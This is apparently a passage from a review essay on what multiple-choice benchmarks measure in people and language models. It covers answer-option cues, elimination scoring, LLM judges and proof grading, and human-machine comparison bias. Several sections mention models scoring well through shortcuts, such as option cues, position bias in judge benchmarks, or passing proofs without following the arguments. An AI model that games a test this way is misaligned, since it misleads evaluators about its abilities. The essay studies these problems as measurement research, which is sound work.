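In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested memory by giving 14 models only the options of medical exam questions and asking them to write the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat that as a sign that a model had seen the question in training, whereas Balepur and colleagues treat a very similar performance as skilled inference. Both groups concede that the other explanation is possible. Memory and inference can also combine. Someone shown only the numbers 8, 23, 38 and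 128 from the remainder item could notice that they all differ by multiples of 15, suspect a question about remainders, and then remember that the answer to a famous puzzle of that kind is 23.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that the models' accuracy in the ordinary format held up on questions the models couldn't reconstruct, so the scores don't seem to depend mainly on memorised questions.

### What newer models gain from options

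The models in the two 2025 papers are now old, but newer ones still do better at choosing an answer than at writing one. Across the 14 models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, which include GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus, average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without. Part of that drop probably comes from ambiguous questions, because a model that gives a sensible answer to one gets no credit if the answer key has a different answer. The researchers kept every question from three benchmarks, whereas the physicians in the American study of medical students first removed the ambiguous ones.

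Models also differ in how much they gain from options, and these differences matter more for rankings than the average gain does. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the two models that lost most without options were those Google had specialised for medicine. On *MRI-Eval* (2026), a medical imaging benchmark, leading models lost about 36 points without options, while the older Llama 3.3 70B lost 56. Chandak and colleagues report that several models changed places in the rankings when they had to write their answers. By contrast, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 questions about current news, with and without options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% without options, but the order of the models stayed the same. The study covered only six models and one day's questions, so it can't show whether rankings would hold on other tests.

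Options can even lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on problems that require tracking what several characters believe about each other's beliefs. Removing the options substantially improved the scores of reasoning models, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When the options were present, the reasoning models tended to abandon step-by-step deduction and look for reasons to support one option or another. E would be negative for such a model, and its multiple-choice score would understate its ability.

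These newer studies leave three gaps. None repeats Raman and colleagues' central comparison, in which the same model reasons either before or after it sees the options. None tests people on the options without the question, so we don't know whether a Ukrainian lawyer would do as well as GPT-5.6. And although Ran and colleagues describe some responses in which a model chose the nearest option, nobody has systematically sorted the traces from questions that a model gets right with options and wrong without them. These questions produce a positive E, and sorting their traces would show how much of it comes from partial knowledge, corrected slips or cues unrelated to the subject.

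## By what rule can legitimate checking be told from illegitimate checking?

When a model sees only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, and picks trees, some researchers would say it has shown partial knowledge, and others would say it has exposed a flaw in the test. Settling such disputes takes a rule about which uses of the options are legitimate. The literature on testing suggests at least five such rules. All of them would rule out guessing from repeated digits in the remainder item, but they differ on harder cases.

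### What the test maker intended

The simplest rule is that checking is legitimate if it fits the test specification, the document in which a test maker sets out what each kind of item should measure. Test makers write the specification before anyone takes the test, which makes it harder to redefine the skill later to match what high scorers do.

Cohen and Upton, in *‘I want to go back to the text’*, asked 32 students to think aloud while they answered practice questions for the reading section of TOEFL, a test of the English that students need at North American universities. They then compared what the students did with what the specification describes. Educational Testing Service, which makes the test, paid for the study.

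One kind of question is meant to measure whether examinees understand a word as the passage uses it. Many students who already knew the word answered from memory rather than from the passage. Answering from memory still shows knowledge of English, though it isn't the process in the specification.

In another kind of question, examinees choose the three sentences out of six that best summarise the passage. It is meant to measure whether they understand the main ideas of a long text. Students mostly judged the sentences one at a time, instead of forming a summary and then looking for it among the options, and they found 88% of the correct sentences. Cohen and Upton point out that the students didn't have to write any summary sentences and had already answered 11 or 12 questions about the same passage. The students did have to tell main ideas from details, but the stated purpose doesn't specify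 whether they should also have been able to find the main ideas unaided.

The rule therefore does not determine whether checking is legitimate when a specification does not address it. It also cannot show that a specification describes the wrong skill for the decisions people will base on the scores.

### What the examinee has to know

Another rule is that checking is legitimate if it succeeds only by using the knowledge the item targets. Language testers make this distinction between test management and test-wiseness. In *The Coming of Age for Research on Test-Taking Strategies*, Cohen defines test-management strategies as ways of responding meaningfully to an item. Test-wiseness strategies use knowledge of the format, or other peripheral information, to avoid the thinking the item should require. For example, rejecting an option because it contradicts the passage is test management, while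 choosing one because it repeats a word from the passage is test-wiseness.

Both examinees use the options and may pick the same one, but only the second could carry out their strategy without understanding the passage. Cohen's review describes a 1987 study by Gordon in which Israeli high-school students with weak English matched words in this way, while those with strong English followed the text as a whole.

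By this standard, the TOEFL students mostly answered legitimately. On inference questions, they returned to the passage for clues 2.4 times per question on average, and used its meaning to discard an option 2.2 times. Cohen and Upton found little test-wiseness, but the students had no time limit and nothing at stake, and they knew researchers were watching, so students in a real exam might use more tricks.

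This rule can give full credit for partial knowledge. An examinee who rejects two of four options for good reasons and then guesses correctly gets the same mark as one who knew the answer. A different scoring method can address this without changing the questions. In 1956, Clyde Coombs and colleagues proposed that examinees cross out every option they believe is wrong. With four options, they earn one point for each wrong option they cross out and lose three points if they cross out the correct one. Crossing out one option at random earns one point three times in four and loses three points one time in four, so it gains nothing on average.

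The table compares this method with ordinary marking for someone who can rule out some distractors and has no idea about the rest.

| Distractors ruled out | Average mark when guessing among the rest | Mark with elimination scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Elimination scoring can give more credit for partial knowledge than ordinary marking does on average, as the third row shows. It removes the gamble between full marks and nothing. It also separates ignorance from error, because an examinee who crosses out the correct answer loses points, while one who crosses out nothing scores zero.

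Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, suggest elimination scoring and other methods to discourage language models from guessing. They note that schools seldom use such methods, partly because students can become anxious, which matters less with models.

However, no scoring method shows why someone crossed out an option. In the remainder item, the examinee who divides by 7 and crosses out 8 and 38 earns two points, and so does the examinee who crosses out 8 and 128 because they distrust extreme values. Elimination scoring measures how many wrong options an examinee ruled out, but applying the same-knowledge rule also requires evidence of how they ruled them out.

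### Whether real situations supply candidates

Kane's chain of inferences starts with performance on the test and ends with performance elsewhere. That last step suggests that checking is legitimate if the situations the score is meant to predict also supply candidate answers to check. This rule doesn't depend on how respectable a strategy looks, so a firm that hires people to review calculations can use a test that rewards checking.

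Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber apply this reasoning to language models. They argue that picking an option tests what they call validation. Such a test suits a model that will judge other models' answers or re-rank candidates, but not one that will write text or code. They estimate that users ask for validation in only 7.2% of the queries in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, while multiple-choice questions make up 71% of the tasks OpenAI reported for GPT-4 and 79% of those on a popular leaderboard.

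Those figures show a mismatch between the tests and what people typed into a chatbot around 2023. They are a poorer guide to what models do now, because a coding system that drafts several fixes and keeps the best one makes many choices that never appear as user queries. How often a task occurs is also a poor measure of how much depends on it.

Under this rule, the same test can be valid for one buyer and invalid for another. Suppose two hospitals use the same exam of clinical vignettes. One wants doctors who can diagnose patients unaided, and the other wants doctors to review diagnoses that software has proposed. The score could be good evidence for the second hospital and weak evidence for the first. One could object to this, but it is consistent with validity theory, since the *Standards* attaches validity to an interpretation for a proposed use and not to the test itself. The objection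 is stronger for a published ranking, because its readers have many different uses in mind and see only one number.

A test must also match its use in whether one of the options is guaranteed to be right. Software may propose five diagnoses that are all wrong, and a reviewer who has only practised choosing the best of five may never have had to reject all five.

### What causes the differences in scores

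Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. This definition doesn't depend on what test makers intend or what buyers want. If we apply it to strategies, checking is legitimate when differences in the ability cause the differences in how well people check.

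A test-taker who has found two of a matrix item's three rules can eliminate more options than one who has found none. The resulting difference in their scores comes from reasoning ability, even though neither solved the item in the intended way. But if two people reason equally well and one scores higher only because of a trick learned on a preparation course, the difference comes from the course.

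The definition is too broad if read literally. Suppose a tenth of the examinees in an arithmetic test have seen the answers beforehand. Arithmetic ability still causes much of the variation in scores, so the test meets both conditions, but nobody would call the leak harmless. The rule for judging a strategy needs to be stricter and require that the strategy not cause systematic score differences between people of equal ability. Few real tests could fully meet that requirement, so in practice the question is how large the differences are.

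Experiments can help answer this question. If coaching in a technique raises scores without teaching anything about the subject, the technique affects scores separately from knowledge of the subject. With language models, researchers can remove a suspected cue and see whether the answer changes, as in the example of the car engine among kitchen objects.

### Whether blocking the strategy improves the score

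The experiments on figural matrices suggest a rule that requires no theory of how examinees think. One group takes the ordinary test, and another takes a version that prevents the strategy. If scores on the second version agree better with outside measures of the ability, the strategy was making the ordinary test a worse measure of that ability. If the agreement is the same, there is little reason to object to the strategy, even if it looks like a trick.

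The rule is hard to apply because small improvements are difficult to detect. Researchers would need about 1,100 people for each version, not about 32, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one between 0.53 and 0.61 in the matrix experiment of Becker and colleagues. A study of ordinary size that finds no improvement therefore can't show that a strategy is legitimate.

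The outside measure can also have the same flaw. If it is another multiple-choice test, people who are good at using the answer options will do well on both, and blocking the strategy on one test could lower the correlation while improving that test. Changing the format can also alter difficulty and reliability, and either change would affect the correlation by itself.

Borsboom and colleagues reject the idea behind this rule. They argue that validation research should study the processes by which an attribute affects the test score, not how the attribute relates to other attributes. For instance, test scores could correlate unusually highly with school grades because neat handwriting raises both. Still, a test maker who cannot observe the process may have to rely on correlations, and a large change in them after a strategy is blocked is at least a reason to look for the cause.

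### Five cases

The table applies the rules to five ways of answering. "Accepts" means that the rule would count the strategy as part of the skill.

| Way of answering | Intent | Same knowledge | Use | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the options into an equation | Rejects in a test of algebra, accepts in one of problem solving | Same as intent | Usually rejects | Accepts if understanding the equation decides who succeeds | Untested |
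| Ruling out listed diagnoses on clinical grounds | Accepts if the exam covers clinical reasoning | Accepts | Accepts only if doctors will get such lists | Mostly accepts | Untested |
| Picking the odd one out | Rejects | Rejects, unless seeing what is odd takes knowledge of the subject | Rejects | Rejects | Probably rejects |
| Grading a proof | Accepts | Accepts if the grader follows the argument | Accepts | Accepts on the same condition | Nothing to block |
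| Choosing a proposal for code | Accepts | Accepts if the reasons are technical | Accepts | Partly accepts | Nothing to block |

The use rule is the strictest in the first two rows, because an engineer solving an equation isn't given four values, one of which must fit, and a doctor isn't given five possible diagnoses with each patient. The same-knowledge rule is more lenient, because an examinee needs to understand equations or diseases to reject an option properly. The third row has "probably" because the evidence is indirect. Arendasy and Sommer improved a matrix test by redesigning its distractors, but the redesign made elimination harder in general, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of searching for the odd one out.

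Most of the conditions in the table concern what the score should mean. The "same knowledge" rule can't be applied to the equation item until someone decides whether the item is meant to test algebra or an understanding of the problem. So the test maker has to decide first which skill is intended and how the score will be used. The test maker can then use the rules about knowledge and causes to judge whether a strategy bypasses that skill, and the outcome rule to judge whether it does enough damage to matter.

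### Choosing between proposals for code

Existing tests of judgment show that checking can still be illegitimate when judging candidates is the declared skill, as in the last two rows.

OpenAI's programming benchmark SWE-Lancer includes 265 tasks in which a model plays a technical manager. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task gives the model a real problem report from an open-source project and several proposals for fixing it. Every proposal restates the problem, explains its cause and suggests a solution. The model earns the project's actual payment for that fix if it picks the proposal closest to the one the maintainers eventually adopted.

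OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, picked the right proposal in 44.2% of the tasks, or 47.2% when it could also inspect the code. Tan and colleagues trained a much smaller model, SWE-Manager-8B, on maintainers' past decisions, which picked the right one in 53.2%. About half of the tasks have five or more proposals, so random guessing would be right at most 27% of the time.

What counts as right depends on the maintainers, so a model that disagrees with them is sometimes making a defensible choice. Tan and colleagues read a sample of 339 similar decisions and classified the main reason for each. Maintainers most often chose a change because it was safer (43%), followed by because it addressed the cause of the problem more deeply (29%) and because it was easier to maintain (16%). In 4% of cases, speed of delivery broke a tie, which someone reading the proposals may be unable to predict.

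A model could also learn which proposals maintainers like without becoming a better judge of code. A second experiment by Tan and colleagues provides some evidence on this. Three models wrote proposals for 198 programming problems, a manager model turned the proposals into a single plan, and one of the three then wrote the code.

| Manager | Right proposal chosen | Problems solved with its plan |
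|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 34.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 55.6% |
| SWE-Manager-8B | 53.2% | 55.6% |

Training helped in both experiments, so the small model probably learned something of practical value. But its lead over GPT-5 in choosing proposals disappeared when the outcome measured was working code, and it earned 36.9% of the total payments attached to the problems, against GPT-5's 45.8%. Part of its lead may reflect the habits of maintainers. Combining proposals into a plan may also take abilities that choosing one doesn't.

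### Judging other models' answers

AI developers use language models to judge other models' answers, and benchmarks for these judges have much the same form. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes two of them. RewardBench contains 2,981 pairs of responses, and a judge should prefer the better one in each pair. JudgeBench has 350 items labeled for objective correctness rather than human preference. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) explains that in RewardBench 2, a judge scores each of four responses from 1 to 10, and the best response should get the highest score.

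All of these fit the use rule, since comparing answers is the judge's job. But a judge can score well for the wrong reason. The original RewardBench data always list the preferred response first, so a judge that always chose the first response would score 100% if nobody changed the order. *Reliability without Validity* randomised the order for each pair to prevent this.

Other irrelevant features are harder to remove. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges' mistakes on 400 RewardBench pairs. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. Six leading judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding five open-weight models raised that number to almost four.

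Shared mistakes could mean that some labels are wrong or that some pairs are hard for every strong model. They could also mean that a feature such as style leads all the top models to pick the worse response. In that case, the scores would partly reflect something other than the ability to judge quality, and agreement between judges would be poor evidence that they had judged well.

### Grading proofs

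A judge choosing between two responses still knows that one is better. A judge grading a single mathematical proof has no such clue, so the task tests verification in the strict sense. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) explicitly requires this in one of its instructions to models, which is to read from the beginning, check that each step follows and report the first error.

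Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built the benchmark IMO-GradingBench from 1,000 model-written proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts had graded each proof from 0 to 7. The models were given only the problem and the proof, and rated the proof as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3, gave the same rating as the experts for 54.0% of the proofs. Blind guessing would give about 25%, because the four ratings are roughly equally common.

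Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested newer models on 200 proofs from the same benchmark, but made the task easier by giving the models a correct solution and counting only whether their pass/fail verdicts matched the experts', where a pass meant a grade of 6 or 7. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the experts on 85.5% of the proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs about a hundredth as much as Opus to run, on 87.5%. The sample was too small to rank the models, and GPT-OSS averaged 85.1% over four runs.

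For comparison, a grader that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time, because most of the proofs were bad. Opus made about half as many errors as that grader would have. Luong and colleagues report that good proofs are rarer for the harder problems, so a grader could also improve its score without following the arguments, by passing proofs of the easy problems and failing the rest.

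The correct solution that Grayzel supplied creates another shortcut, because a grader can compare two texts without deciding whether either is sound. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik and colleagues gave the models no solution, and Grayzel cites their finding that cheap models were about 10% less accurate than leading ones. In Grayzel's study, where the models had a solution, the best cheap models did as well as the leading ones. The two studies differ in other ways too, but Grayzel's explanation, that the solution leaves the judge with less to work out, is plausible.

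Comparing a proof's text with a reference solution fails when the proof is correct but uses a different method. Human graders for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, were told to judge the logic of each proof and to give full credit for methods that the reference solution didn't use. Luong and colleagues found that their automatic grader, which was given a reference solution, was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional proofs and also missed some serious logical errors. By the same-knowledge rule, an item would test a grader better if reaching the right verdict required departing from the reference solution.

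Experts don't always agree with each other, either. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which covers research-level mathematics, different graders gave a solution the same score on a scale from 0 to 3 in 56.2% of comparisons, and scores within one point of each other in 89.6%. They agreed much more often about whether the final result was correct (93.7%) than about whether the logic was faulty (66.7%). So a model's grade that differs from one expert's may still match another's.

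A mathematician also wants more from a check than agreement with graders. When Grayzel passed a proof only if three cheap models all passed it, experts had failed about one in seven of the passing proofs. That error rate may be low enough for comparing models over hundreds of proofs, but it is too high to trust the check on any single proof.

### Checking one's own candidates

People also check possible answers when a question doesn't supply any. A student who guesses and adjusts in the ticket problem does this, and so does anyone who substitutes a solution back into an equation. This is normally legitimate under the first four rules, and the outcome rule would give little reason to disallow it, because the student has to think of the possible answers and can do the same outside the test.

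Supplied candidate answers are different because they carry information. If each yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, it takes about 20 questions to find one whole number among a million, but only two to find the correct answer among four options. For an examinee who starts with no idea, the list therefore provides as much information as the other 18 questions would. It helps less if the examinee has already narrowed the answer down, and it can mislead, since item writers often build distractors from common mistakes. Katz and colleagues counted the wrong answers given by students working without options. About half of those answers were on the list in the multiple-choice version, where they would have looked like confirmation.

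When people or models write their own candidate answers, there is also no guarantee that the list contains a right one. In the SWE-Lancer tasks, one proposal always matches the adopted solution, but the proposals that models wrote for Tan and colleagues' second experiment might all have been wrong. A manager that could only choose would then have had to forward a bad plan, even if it had detected the problem, so Tan and colleagues let it correct and combine the proposals.

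With SWE-Manager-8B in this role, the system solved 110 of the 198 problems, compared with 96 when the model that wrote the code worked alone. It solved 31 problems that the lone model had missed, but missed 17 that the lone model had solved. Nine of the 110 were problems that none of the three proposal-writing models had solved alone. The manager may have combined correct parts of several faulty proposals, as Tan and colleagues believe, but one of those models might also have solved some of the nine on a second attempt.

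## Why is the same strategy judged differently in people and in AI systems?

Teachers tell students to cross out the options they know are wrong, and elimination scoring awards points for it. When a language model does the same, researchers often take it as a sign that the model's score is inflated. Raman and colleagues call it exploitation. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes models as relying on pattern recognition instead of robust reasoning, and as sometimes answering correctly even when key parts of the question are missing.

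Part of the difference is in what gets blamed. Test makers also dislike clues in the answer options. *Prompting the Question* notes that the item-writing guide of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which sets the standard for American medical exam questions, emphasises avoiding cueing. But if a clue slips through, examiners blame the question and let the student who spotted it keep the mark, whereas researchers tend to blame a model that uses one.

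A clue that reveals the correct option inflates a student's score as well as a model's, no matter who is to blame. Judging the two differently therefore needs a justification other than blame. One possibility is that models differ from people in ways that change what a score of 80% shows about them. Another is that readers draw different conclusions from the two scores. In that case the strategy is no worse in a model, and it would be just as misleading in a person if readers drew the same conclusion about that person.

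### What people conclude from the scores

Many exams only rank people who all saw the same options, whereas readers usually take a model's score as a level of ability. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, a review of such scores, explains that researchers use licensing exams to help determine whether models have the knowledge expected of licensed physicians. The best models' scores are of little use for ranking them anyway. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, with no significant difference between any two.

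However, a licensing exam is meant to establish people's level too. Passing it means that a doctor knows enough to practise, however many others know more. Examiners set the pass mark for questions with options, so it allows, at least roughly, for the help that a typical doctor gets from the options. A model that gets more help than a doctor can reach the same mark with less knowledge. So the difference between ranks and levels doesn't justify a double standard by itself, but it makes it important to measure how much the options help people and models.

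A doctor's exam score also has other evidence behind it. Before practising alone, doctors treat patients under supervision and pass other assessments, and *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* cites research linking success in licensing exams to better patient outcomes. A benchmark score often has no such evidence behind it. This is a good reason to rely less on the benchmark score, but it doesn't make the doctor's use of the options any more legitimate. If a doctor got some answers from clues that question writers carelessly left in the options, the exam score was too high, even though a supervisor may later notice the gaps in the doctor's knowledge.

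The link between exam scores and patient outcomes also comes only from people who had trained as health professionals, and it may not hold for anyone else. A tutor who has taught from thousands of past exam questions could pass the exam without ever having met a patient, but no hospital would let the tutor treat patients because of that score. The objection is that the other evidence of competence is missing, and it applies to people as well as machines.

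Critics of multiple-choice benchmarks also argue that people seldom ask models to choose from a list. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimated that 7.2% of requests do so, though that may be out of date. Whatever the current figure, doctors don't get ready-made lists of diagnoses either, so anyone who rejects a model's score for this reason should also doubt a medical student's.

These arguments are all about the conclusions people draw from test scores. They would apply to any examinee, human or AI, if readers took the score as a level of ability, if there were no other evidence of that ability, or if the examinee's work didn't involve ready-made options.

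### How much the options help models and people

Comparing the examinees themselves requires giving people and models the same questions. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) created FreeMedQA, a benchmark that pairs medical multiple-choice questions with versions that have no options. Removing the options lowered the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B by an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 22 points for people.

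A difference of this size would matter for a pass mark. Suppose a doctor and a model both score 70% with answer options. If their scores drop by the average for doctors and for models when the options are removed, the doctor would answer 48% of the questions correctly and the model only 31%.

The two falls aren't directly comparable, because a group that can answer fewer open questions has more to gain from options. Options could have turned the same share of failures into correct answers in both groups only if the models failed about 1.8 times as many open questions as people did. Among the American medical students in Mee and colleagues' exam, options turned 43% of failures into correct answers. At that rate, the models would have to fail 92% of the open questions to gain 39 points, which is hard to believe of a group that includes GPT-4o. The models therefore probably did get more out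 of the options than people did.

All three models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, answer options turned 64% of the models' failures into correct answers. The students' figure was 43%, but some of the difference probably comes from ambiguous questions, which only the American exam left out.

Singh and colleagues also hid more and more of the question stem. With all of it hidden, the models still chose correctly 6.7 percentage points more often than chance on average, and GPT-4o reached 37%. Clues in the options alone can't explain most of the 39-point gain. On four-option questions, 6.7 points above chance is about 32% correct. If the models had failed 60% of the open questions and then got 32% of those right from the options alone, they would have gained about 19 points, mostly by luck. The rest of the gain must come from using the question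 and the options together, which includes partial knowledge as well as less legitimate methods.

### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

One way to separate these methods from medical knowledge is to ask about something nobody can know. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. Two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expanded it into textbooks and then wrote 488 four-option questions from them.

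Models that had never seen the textbooks answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. Two physicians, who hadn't seen them either, each answered 27% of a sample of 100 questions correctly, about what guessing would give. With so few questions, either physician's true rate could be as high as about 36%, still far below 64%.

In its written reasoning, one model, DeepSeek-V3, invented facts about the organ, assumed that the organ's diseases resembled real autoimmune diseases, and preferred highly specific answers because exam writers often make the correct option more specific. Griot and colleagues point out that people use such strategies too, though to a lesser extent, for instance by avoiding options that contain "always" or "never".

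The physicians' scores may make the difference between people and models look larger than it is. The physicians said they resorted to guessing because the questions relied on invented terms, and they had no exam result at stake. The models may also have had an advantage because other models wrote the questions. Griot and colleagues found that scores were high whichever of the two models wrote the questions, so the effect doesn't depend on one model's habits. But language models may share habits of phrasing that a physician wouldn't notice.

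People can do very well when the clues are easier to spot. WGU Labs is building an AI system that writes tests for skills learned outside school, and it wanted to know whether the system's questions gave away their answers. It gave 12 technology students 20 three-option questions each, about either nursing or elementary education, with the stem removed from half of them. Most of the students said they knew little about the subject, but the group chose correctly 67% of the time overall, twice the rate for guessing, and did about as well without the stem as with it.

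The correct options tended to be longer and sound more professional. In one item, two of the three options were "fixed mindset" and "growth mindset", and the obvious pairing suggested that one of them was the answer. The students scored higher on education (76%) than on nursing (58%), perhaps because everyone has been to school and can recognise what a sensible teacher would do. Twelve students are too few to estimate the size of these effects reliably, but the study shows that people can answer from the options alone.

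Both studies had only a handful of human participants and used very different questions, so the 27% and the 67% can't show how people in general compare with models. They do suggest that people and models differ less in whether they use clues than in which clues they can use. Common sense about classrooms helps a student pick the professional-sounding answer, but it doesn't help a physician choose between invented hormones. A model seems to find useful clues in both cases, so a question may contain clues for a model even when a human reviewer sees none. Two physicians had rated the quality of the Glianorex questions at almost 7 out of 7.

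### Abilities that come apart

People tend to acquire related abilities together. Someone who can pick the right treatment for pneumonia has usually read about the disease, seen patients who had it and learned how to examine them. Examiners can therefore test one ability and make reasonable guesses about the others. A model might have learned to pick the treatment without acquiring the other abilities.

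Some evidence supports this. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared models with two physicians on an exam about prenatal diagnosis. The models did at least as well as both physicians on factual multiple-choice questions and on matching questions. But on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored as much as 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

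*LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), an epocrates summary for clinicians, describes a 2026 study that tested 21 models on separate steps of a diagnosis. The models did relatively well at naming the final diagnosis in standardised cases but consistently struggled with differential diagnosis, in which a physician lists the diseases that could explain the symptoms. A multiple-choice exam supplies this list. It is natural to assume that a human doctor who names the correct diagnosis started from a decent list of possibilities, but the same assumption about these models would often be wrong.

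Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested the assumptions behind such inferences more directly. Their study, which later appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, starts from the observation that examiners accept licensing questions as a test of people but that models may differ in ways that matter. They identified three assumptions that have to hold if a score on these questions is to say anything about medical practice:

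- The examinee applies knowledge and doesn't just remember the question.
- The examinee gives the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- The examinee can recognise when none of the answers is right.

Researchers altered the questions in medical benchmarks to test each assumption on eight models of different sizes, with and without reasoning. Larger models were less affected by the changes than smaller ones, but overall none of the assumptions held. Small models often relied on memory even though they had the relevant knowledge. All the models did badly when none of the options was correct, a situation that multiple-choice tests normally rule out.

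Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports on an experiment by Bedi and colleagues in which minor changes to medical questions lowered some models' accuracy from 80% to 42%.

These results are good reasons not to interpret a model's exam score the way we would a doctor's. They are weaker evidence that models differ from people, because examiners have mostly accepted the three assumptions for people without testing them. Students also memorise past questions, and the wording of a question can mislead them. An examinee who expects one option to be correct may well choose 128 in the misprinted remainder item. To show that only models violate the assumptions, researchers would have to give the altered questions to medical students as well.

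The prenatal exam has a similar problem. The 25-point gap comes from comparing the models with the chief physician, but on the whole exam the models matched or beat a mid-career colleague. How far models seem to fall short of human reasoning may depend on which doctor they are compared with.

### Time to examine every option

A student has perhaps a minute and a half for each question, while a model can consider every option at length and never gets tired. *When AI models take the exam* compares five models with 442 medical students under these unequal conditions. Both groups answered the same multiple-choice exams, which deducted points for wrong answers, in four clinical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain. The models' average scores ranged from 7.46 to 9.88 out of 10, and the students' course averages from 4.28 to 7.32. The models answered every question, although the penalty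 often gives an unsure student reason to leave one blank.

Time seems relevant to what such scores mean, but there is little sign that it explains how models benefit from options. If long deliberation were the main advantage, instructing a model to reason step by step should help it greatly on questions it can answer only by using clues. On the Glianorex questions, this instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 70.1% to 70.3%. With the stems removed, it lowered the score from 46.5% to 45.5%. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a dedicated reasoning model, and a model that reasons for longer might gain more. However, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also found that reasoning helped less often when models saw only the options.

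A time limit is a condition of the test, not a property of the examinee. Exam boards give some students with disabilities extra time, and few people would say that this makes eliminating answer options a form of cheating. If a score should show how well someone works under time pressure, a test maker can limit a model's reasoning as well as a student's time. If speed doesn't matter, the problem is the student's time limit, which may hide what the student could do with longer to think.

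### Unequal treatment in comparisons of people and machines

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that psychologists who study people take both possibilities seriously. Researchers who study language models mostly look for reasons why a model might succeed without competence, and seldom for reasons why it might fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf regard this asymmetry as a sign of bias unless someone can justify it.

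They describe two forms of the bias. The first, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure shows a lack of competence when something incidental caused it. In one study, people did better than models at following sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When another researcher, Lampinen, showed models a few examples before the task, they did as well as people or better.

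The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is more relevant to exam strategies because it concerns successes. It is the assumption that a model can't really have an ability if it uses a different method from people. Competence depends instead on how general and flexible the method is. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums isn't competent, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in the table. A model that has learned a general method is competent, even if no person adds that way.

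Eliminating options is an unusual case because critics object to models doing what students do. The test of generality still applies. A method that works only with a list containing the right answer is not a general way to diagnose patients. It isn't biased to say so about a model, and the criticism applies equally to a student who depends on that method. But knowing that a symptom rules out a disease is useful with or without a list, and if it counts in a student's favour, it should count in a model's.

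In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposes three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: placing human limits on machines, placing machine limits on people, and adapting the task to each. He draws on research with infants and animals, where psychologists try to remove incidental obstacles before concluding that a creature lacks an ability. For example, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface.

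His example of placing machine limits on people is in effect a multiple-choice test. Some image classifiers confidently label meaningless visual patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Nobody would describe the pattern that way if asked what it was. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed set of labels, so Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels too, including the one the machine chose. People agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. They thought the pattern looked more like a crossword puzzle than like a bagel or a starfish, not that it was one.

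The format had made people and machines seem more different than they were. Someone could make the same mistake with exams by comparing a model that picks from five options with a doctor who talks to patients, and attributing the whole difference to the model. FreeMedQA avoids this by comparing the effect of the format on both. Models' scores still fell more than people's when the options were removed, so equal treatment doesn't always make differences disappear. Firestone makes this point with chimpanzees. They can't pronounce English words, but one that researchers taught sign language still failed to learn its grammar, which is better evidence of a real difference.

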